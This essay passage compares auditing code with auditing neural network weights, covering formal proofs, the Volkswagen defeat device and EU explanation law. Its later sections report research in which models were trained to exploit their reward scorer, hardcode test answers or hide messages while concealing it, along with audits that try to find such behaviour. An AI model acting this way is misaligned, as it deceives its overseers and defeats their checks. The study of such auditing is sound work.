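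The second proof uses the fact that attention averages what it copies. To cover the list 5, 9, 40, 12, it checks simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

The last two rows differ in how they handle quantities that change together. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case for each part gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the predictable part of one quantity into the other before looking for the worst case.

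More faithful explanations also tended to give better guarantees, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that had learned to combine permutations. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in roughly a third of the time needed to try every input. Earlier explanations of these networks hadn't led to any useful guarantee, which revealed gaps in those explanations.

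The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In Gross and colleagues' transformers, one component of the attention calculation is about 620 times larger than the next, so a proof can safely approximate the whole calculation by that component. But approximating each matrix separately leaves several small errors, and the proof must assume that they combine in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The verifier that tracked p and q separately had the same problem, but a simple combination solved it there. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

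They tested only one-layer networks on a simple task, without the normalisation or separate calculating units that language models use. They suggest that larger networks may need estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

### Moving learned skills into proved code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose training a network to learn a skill, then using AI tools to extract the skill, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets requirements set by people. People would run the code instead of the network, so they wouldn't need to prove anything about a large network. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof either, because a much simpler program could check it. The proposal also includes hardware that runs code only if it comes with a valid proof.

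Parts of this plan exist on a small scale. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, extracts short programs from RNNs, and AI systems already write machine-checked mathematics. If an extracted program matches its network on only 90% of inputs, a proof about the program doesn't apply to the network. Running the program in place of the network avoids this problem, but the program may lack some of the network's skill. Nobody has yet extracted a program that can do what a language model does.

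Critics doubt that the proofs would cover the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof gives guarantees about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. Nobody has an adequate model of how a society would respond to a piece of advice, or of everything a new molecule might do in a body. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

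The requirements are also hard to write. Proving that a system never helps anyone build a weapon requires a formal definition of "helps". Much simpler tasks have the same problem. Kohler and colleagues wanted to verify small policies for tasks such as landing a spacecraft. One useful question there is whether the policy ever pushes down when the spacecraft is near the ground. They call designing questions that cover all the risks an open problem, and instead used 500 random questions per task.

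David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, respond to some of these concerns in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposed system includes an explicit model of the world, which people can inspect and improve, along with a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm will never happen. Another reply is to start with problems where the requirements can be precise, such as ensuring that software doesn't leak a secret key.

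These replies are good reasons to prove more software correct, as seL4's developers did. They don't support the claim in the full title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A probability calculated from a poor model of human behaviour isn't a reliable guarantee, even if the calculation is correct.

### Which obstacles code would remove

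Rewriting a skill as code can remove obstacles to proof that come from the network's form. The Python adder stores exact bits, so its proof doesn't have to account for mixed coordinates or growing errors. Extracted code doesn't always have this advantage. The raw xor program that Zhang and colleagues recovered contains constants such as 0.41 and 3.57, so a proof about it would still have to account for small numerical errors. Code can also introduce loops that may never stop, a problem that a network with a fixed number of layers doesn't have.

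Other obstacles to proof remain whether a procedure is written as code or stored as weights. Code that accepts any ten-token string has as many possible inputs as a network that does, and 3-SAT is equally hard in both.

The lack of a specification is a separate problem. Addition has a one-line specification that doesn't depend on how anyone computes the answer. A proof that a car's software recognises every pedestrian would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, and engineers train networks for this task largely because nobody knows how to write that definition.

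## What an auditor can do with code and with weights

Auditors rarely have a complete specification to prove a system against, so they usually ask narrower questions. What does the system do in a given case, and why? Can it ever take a specific forbidden action? Has it changed since the last inspection?

An auditor can find out what a system does in one case about equally easily from code or weights, because either can be run. The hard part is reproducing the original conditions. A program's answer may depend on a settings file or the date. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so to repeat an answer exactly, the auditor needs the same random numbers and any hidden instructions the company put before the user's text. Whether the system is code or weights matters more for the other questions.

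### The Volkswagen emissions software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published speed profile. Volkswagen's software recognised the profile and weakened some emission controls outside the test, so some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

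Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software recognised a test. They had no source code. They read the compiled software of the Bosch engine controller, along with engineering documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online, and checked that key parts of the two matched. The diagram of the crucial logic is on page 3,102 of 8,771. In simplified form, the logic is:

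```python
if engine_starting and temperatures_ok and air_pressure >= 795:
    testing = True
for test in known_tests:
    if distance < test.low(time) or distance > test.high(time):
        test.ruled_out = True        # for the rest of the drive
if all(test.ruled_out for test in known_tests):
    testing = False
```

The curves `low` and `high` give the shortest and longest distance a car should have covered by a given time in one official test. Suppose a test allows between 4 and 6 kilometres after ten minutes. A car on a motorway might have covered 15 by then, so the software rules that test out. Once it has ruled out every test on its list, it switches to the dirtier settings. The starting conditions are easy to meet (for example, the coolant only has to be between −50 and 140 °C), so ordinary drives can begin in test mode too.

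The documents label the variable `testing` the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests that it relates to engine noise. This is an extreme case of the misleading labels that Wentworth warned about. The structure revealed the variable's purpose, because several of the curves closely follow official test cycles.

The explicit form also let the researchers automate the search. Their tool, CurveDiff, searches compiled code for instructions that read two curves at the same point in time and check whether a distance lies between them. It successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's software, in under two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device (software that weakens emission controls outside tests) in 406.

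Volkswagen had already admitted to cheating, but reading the code showed how the software recognised a test and which versions could do it. It also showed that in at least 247 versions, detecting a test changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. Contag and colleagues found another defeat device in the Fiat 500X, which they believe nobody had publicly identified before.

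A search like this is much better at showing that a program can cheat than that it can't. CurveDiff looks only for curves, so it would miss a device like Fiat's, which uses a timer, and the 518 versions in which it found nothing could contain some other trick. Code is also limited evidence of who intended what. Contag and colleagues concluded that Bosch had created the devices and the carmakers had enabled them, but they relied partly on the copyright notices and customer names in the documents.

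Suppose Volkswagen had instead trained a small network to control the engine, using examples with low emissions on the test profiles and high emissions elsewhere. CurveDiff would have found no curves. But an auditor with the weights could simulate millions of drives, varying the distance covered after ten minutes until the emission settings suddenly changed. This would be practical because the controller has few inputs. In a language model, the trigger could be any phrase, and there are too many phrases to try.

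### Disclosing source code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Legal scholars have often proposed publishing it to hold automated decisions to account.

Disclosing source code is often insufficient because most people can't read it, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security software that went unnoticed from 2011 to 2014, even though the code was public and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it. Similarly, in experiments, people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its mistakes.

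Source code is even less informative when a system learns its rule from data, because it shows only the learning method. The same code could train an RNN to add or to subtract, depending on the examples. Publishing the weights as well would disclose the learned rule, but in a form that few people could use.

Even if a tax agency publishes a clear rule for selecting returns to audit, someone whose return is selected may wonder whether the agency followed the rule or an official picked the return. Publishing everything about the decision could expose private data, and publishing the rule could help tax cheats avoid audits.

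Auditors often don't need disclosure because they can use other kinds of evidence. For cars, *Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation, gives a seven-step method based on vehicle tests. For official decisions, Kroll and colleagues propose tools from cryptography. Before making any decisions, an agency combines its rule with a secret random number, runs the result through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a different rule that produces the same fingerprint. If a court later inspects the rule, it can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the agency hasn't replaced the rule.

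A zero-knowledge proof can also convince an applicant that a decision follows from the rule behind the fingerprint without revealing the rule, although producing the proof takes far more computation than applying the rule. In a lottery, the agency can also commit to its random numbers in advance, so officials can't keep redrawing until they like the result. Kroll and colleagues show how to redesign the US diversity visa lottery with such tools.

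These methods work for weights as well as code, because anyone can fingerprint a file without understanding it. They establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that an authority announced its rules and applied them consistently. They don't test whether the rules are good, so a network that consistently discriminates against some applicants would pass.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues more broadly that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, disputing critics who describe software as a black box. The 2017 article makes the related point that choosing a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. This is a good reason to hold the organisation responsible for its choice, but it doesn't help an auditor predict what the network will do.

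### Looking for hidden behaviour in weights

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped.

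Games like this are hard to repeat with human auditors, because they can't forget the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead gave an AI auditor 56 models to investigate. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

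The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The table gives its success rate with ordinary chat and with some of the extra tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviours found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
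| Model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools needs access to the network's internals. For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a variety of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with chat alone.

Access to the internals helped in some cases. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

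One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with a tool that picks out features in the activations, much as Lindsey and colleagues did, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped the auditor find it. When the auditor made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

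These results partly measure the auditor's skill. One hidden behaviour was to write the expected test answers directly into code. The feature tool pointed to programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Haiku often ignored useful tools or followed misleading clues, and they think the gap between raw tools and well-prepared ones may narrow as agents improve. The benchmark is therefore not strong evidence that weights are of little use to an auditor. A human team with more time might use them better, and having the weights would also let the team run every prompting test.

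An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. On the hardest group of models, the auditor's success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, even with ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would accuse a harmless one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted through narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge in other ways. In theory, a developer can plant behaviour that no feasible test would detect, even one with full access to the weights.

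### Written reasoning as a record

An auditor can explain why a program gave an answer by logging the value of each variable as the program runs. The closest equivalent for a language model is its written reasoning, such as the pairs "462, 147" and "147, 21" in the earlier example of Euclid's method, where the answer is 21. This record is partly symbolic because the pairs are discrete text, but the rule for getting from one pair to the next is still in the weights.

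An auditor can test whether the model uses the text by changing it. If the auditor replaces 147 with 150, Euclid's method continues with "150, 12", "12, 6" and "6, 0", so the answer becomes 6. A model that answers 6 is relying on the written pair, while one that still answers 21 either found the answer another way or corrected the change.

The record can also be incomplete or wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when its features showed a different method. It gave that description after answering, though, and reasoning that a model writes before it answers can affect the answer.

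AI companies also check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and call how useful it is for this purpose a model's monitorability. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen. Auditors therefore can't assume that a good result for one model's reasoning will hold for the next, even if the text looks just as clear.

### Detecting a change

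An auditor who has the code can compare two versions and read the lines that differ. Contag and colleagues used documents and compiled software to trace how Volkswagen's test detection developed. The documents from 2005 and 2006 include the acoustic condition but no curves. There were five pairs of curves in 2007, seven by 2009 and ten in later software. In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, some software for the Passat also began to check whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees. A driver has no reason to turn the wheel that far when the car is on rollers, so the check made it easier to distinguish road driving from a test.

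An auditor can also list every difference between two sets of weights, but the list is hard to interpret. The readable and disguised adders give the same sums despite having very different weights, whereas switching off only three neurons ruined Qwen2.5-72B.

Comparing activations can be more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. It identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that relied only on prompting. But narrow training seems to leave unusually clear traces, so a broader update might be harder to recognise.

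A fingerprint can reveal that a file of code or weights has changed, but the auditor still has to know that this file is the one in use. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post with the same title as the law article, notes that it is very hard to tell which software a computer is running at a given moment. Customers who use a language model over the internet have the same problem, because they see only its answers.

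Knowing that a file has changed also doesn't show whether the change matters. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the developer's initial assessment didn't plan for and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Renaming every variable in a program changes its fingerprint but wouldn't normally be a substantial modification. Retraining a network might be one, and someone would have to test the new version to find out.

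### Programs and proofs written by a network

Some systems combine the two forms. An opaque network writes a program or a proof, and people check and use the result.

Proofs are the clearest case. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

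Code more often comes with tests, which are weaker evidence. Suppose a model has to write a function for the greatest common divisor, and the tests use the pairs 1071 and 462, and 89 and 55. This program passes both:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    return 21 if a == 1071 else 1
```

Asking the model for a program has made the cheating easier to catch. A reader would notice the trick in the code immediately, but it would be much harder to see in a network's weights.

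Readable code only helps an auditor if someone reads it, and a coding agent can write code faster than people can review it. If an agent writes 10,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer covers 300 lines an hour, each day's code takes about 33 hours to read. Reviewers can use tests or another AI system to decide what to read first, but then the audit depends on how good those tools are.

Checking a program or a proof also provides little evidence about the network that wrote it. A correct proof shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not how the model found the proof or how it will behave in another task. One AuditBench model hides messages in its output only when it classifies that output as training data for other models, so an auditor could check all of its ordinary code and find nothing wrong. Bad work is more informative. The false `gcd` program, for example, is evidence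 that the model that wrote it will sometimes cheat on tests.

How much this matters depends on whether the network stays in use. Kasenberg and colleagues no longer needed Gemini once they had their evolved programs, but a company whose coding agent changes its software every day has to keep checking the agent's work.

### Legal duties to explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, didn't give her enough information about how it had reached the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025 and summarised the ruling in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

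Under the ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggests that it may help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

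Suppose a lender adds one point for every €100 of monthly income, subtracts eight for each missed payment and requires 15 points. An applicant with a monthly income of €2,000 and one missed payment gets 12 points, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender could explain that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, or with an income of €2,300. A lender that uses a neural network can find similar explanations by changing the applicant's data and running the network again, without understanding any of its weights.

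That lender has a harder time describing the principles the network applied. A simple program that copies most of the network's decisions might explain them clearly, but it could give the wrong reason for a particular one. The word "actually" in the ruling therefore makes faithfulness a practical legal concern, although the press release doesn't specify how a company should demonstrate it.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It doesn't require developers to replace a network with a readable program. Recital 72 gives the opacity and complexity of some AI systems as the reason for such requirements. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment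 and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, Article 13 will apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies to most stand-alone high-risk systems. It covers decisions based on them that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc therefore argues that it matters only for people who can't get an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the law behind the Austrian case.

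Regulators get more access than individuals. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data, where they need this for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have not settled the matter. For a conventional program, this means regulators get the most direct evidence last. For a trained network, the data may well be more useful than the source code, which shows only how the network learned. Article 74 doesn't mention weights by name, although the three teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's game had both the weights and the training data.
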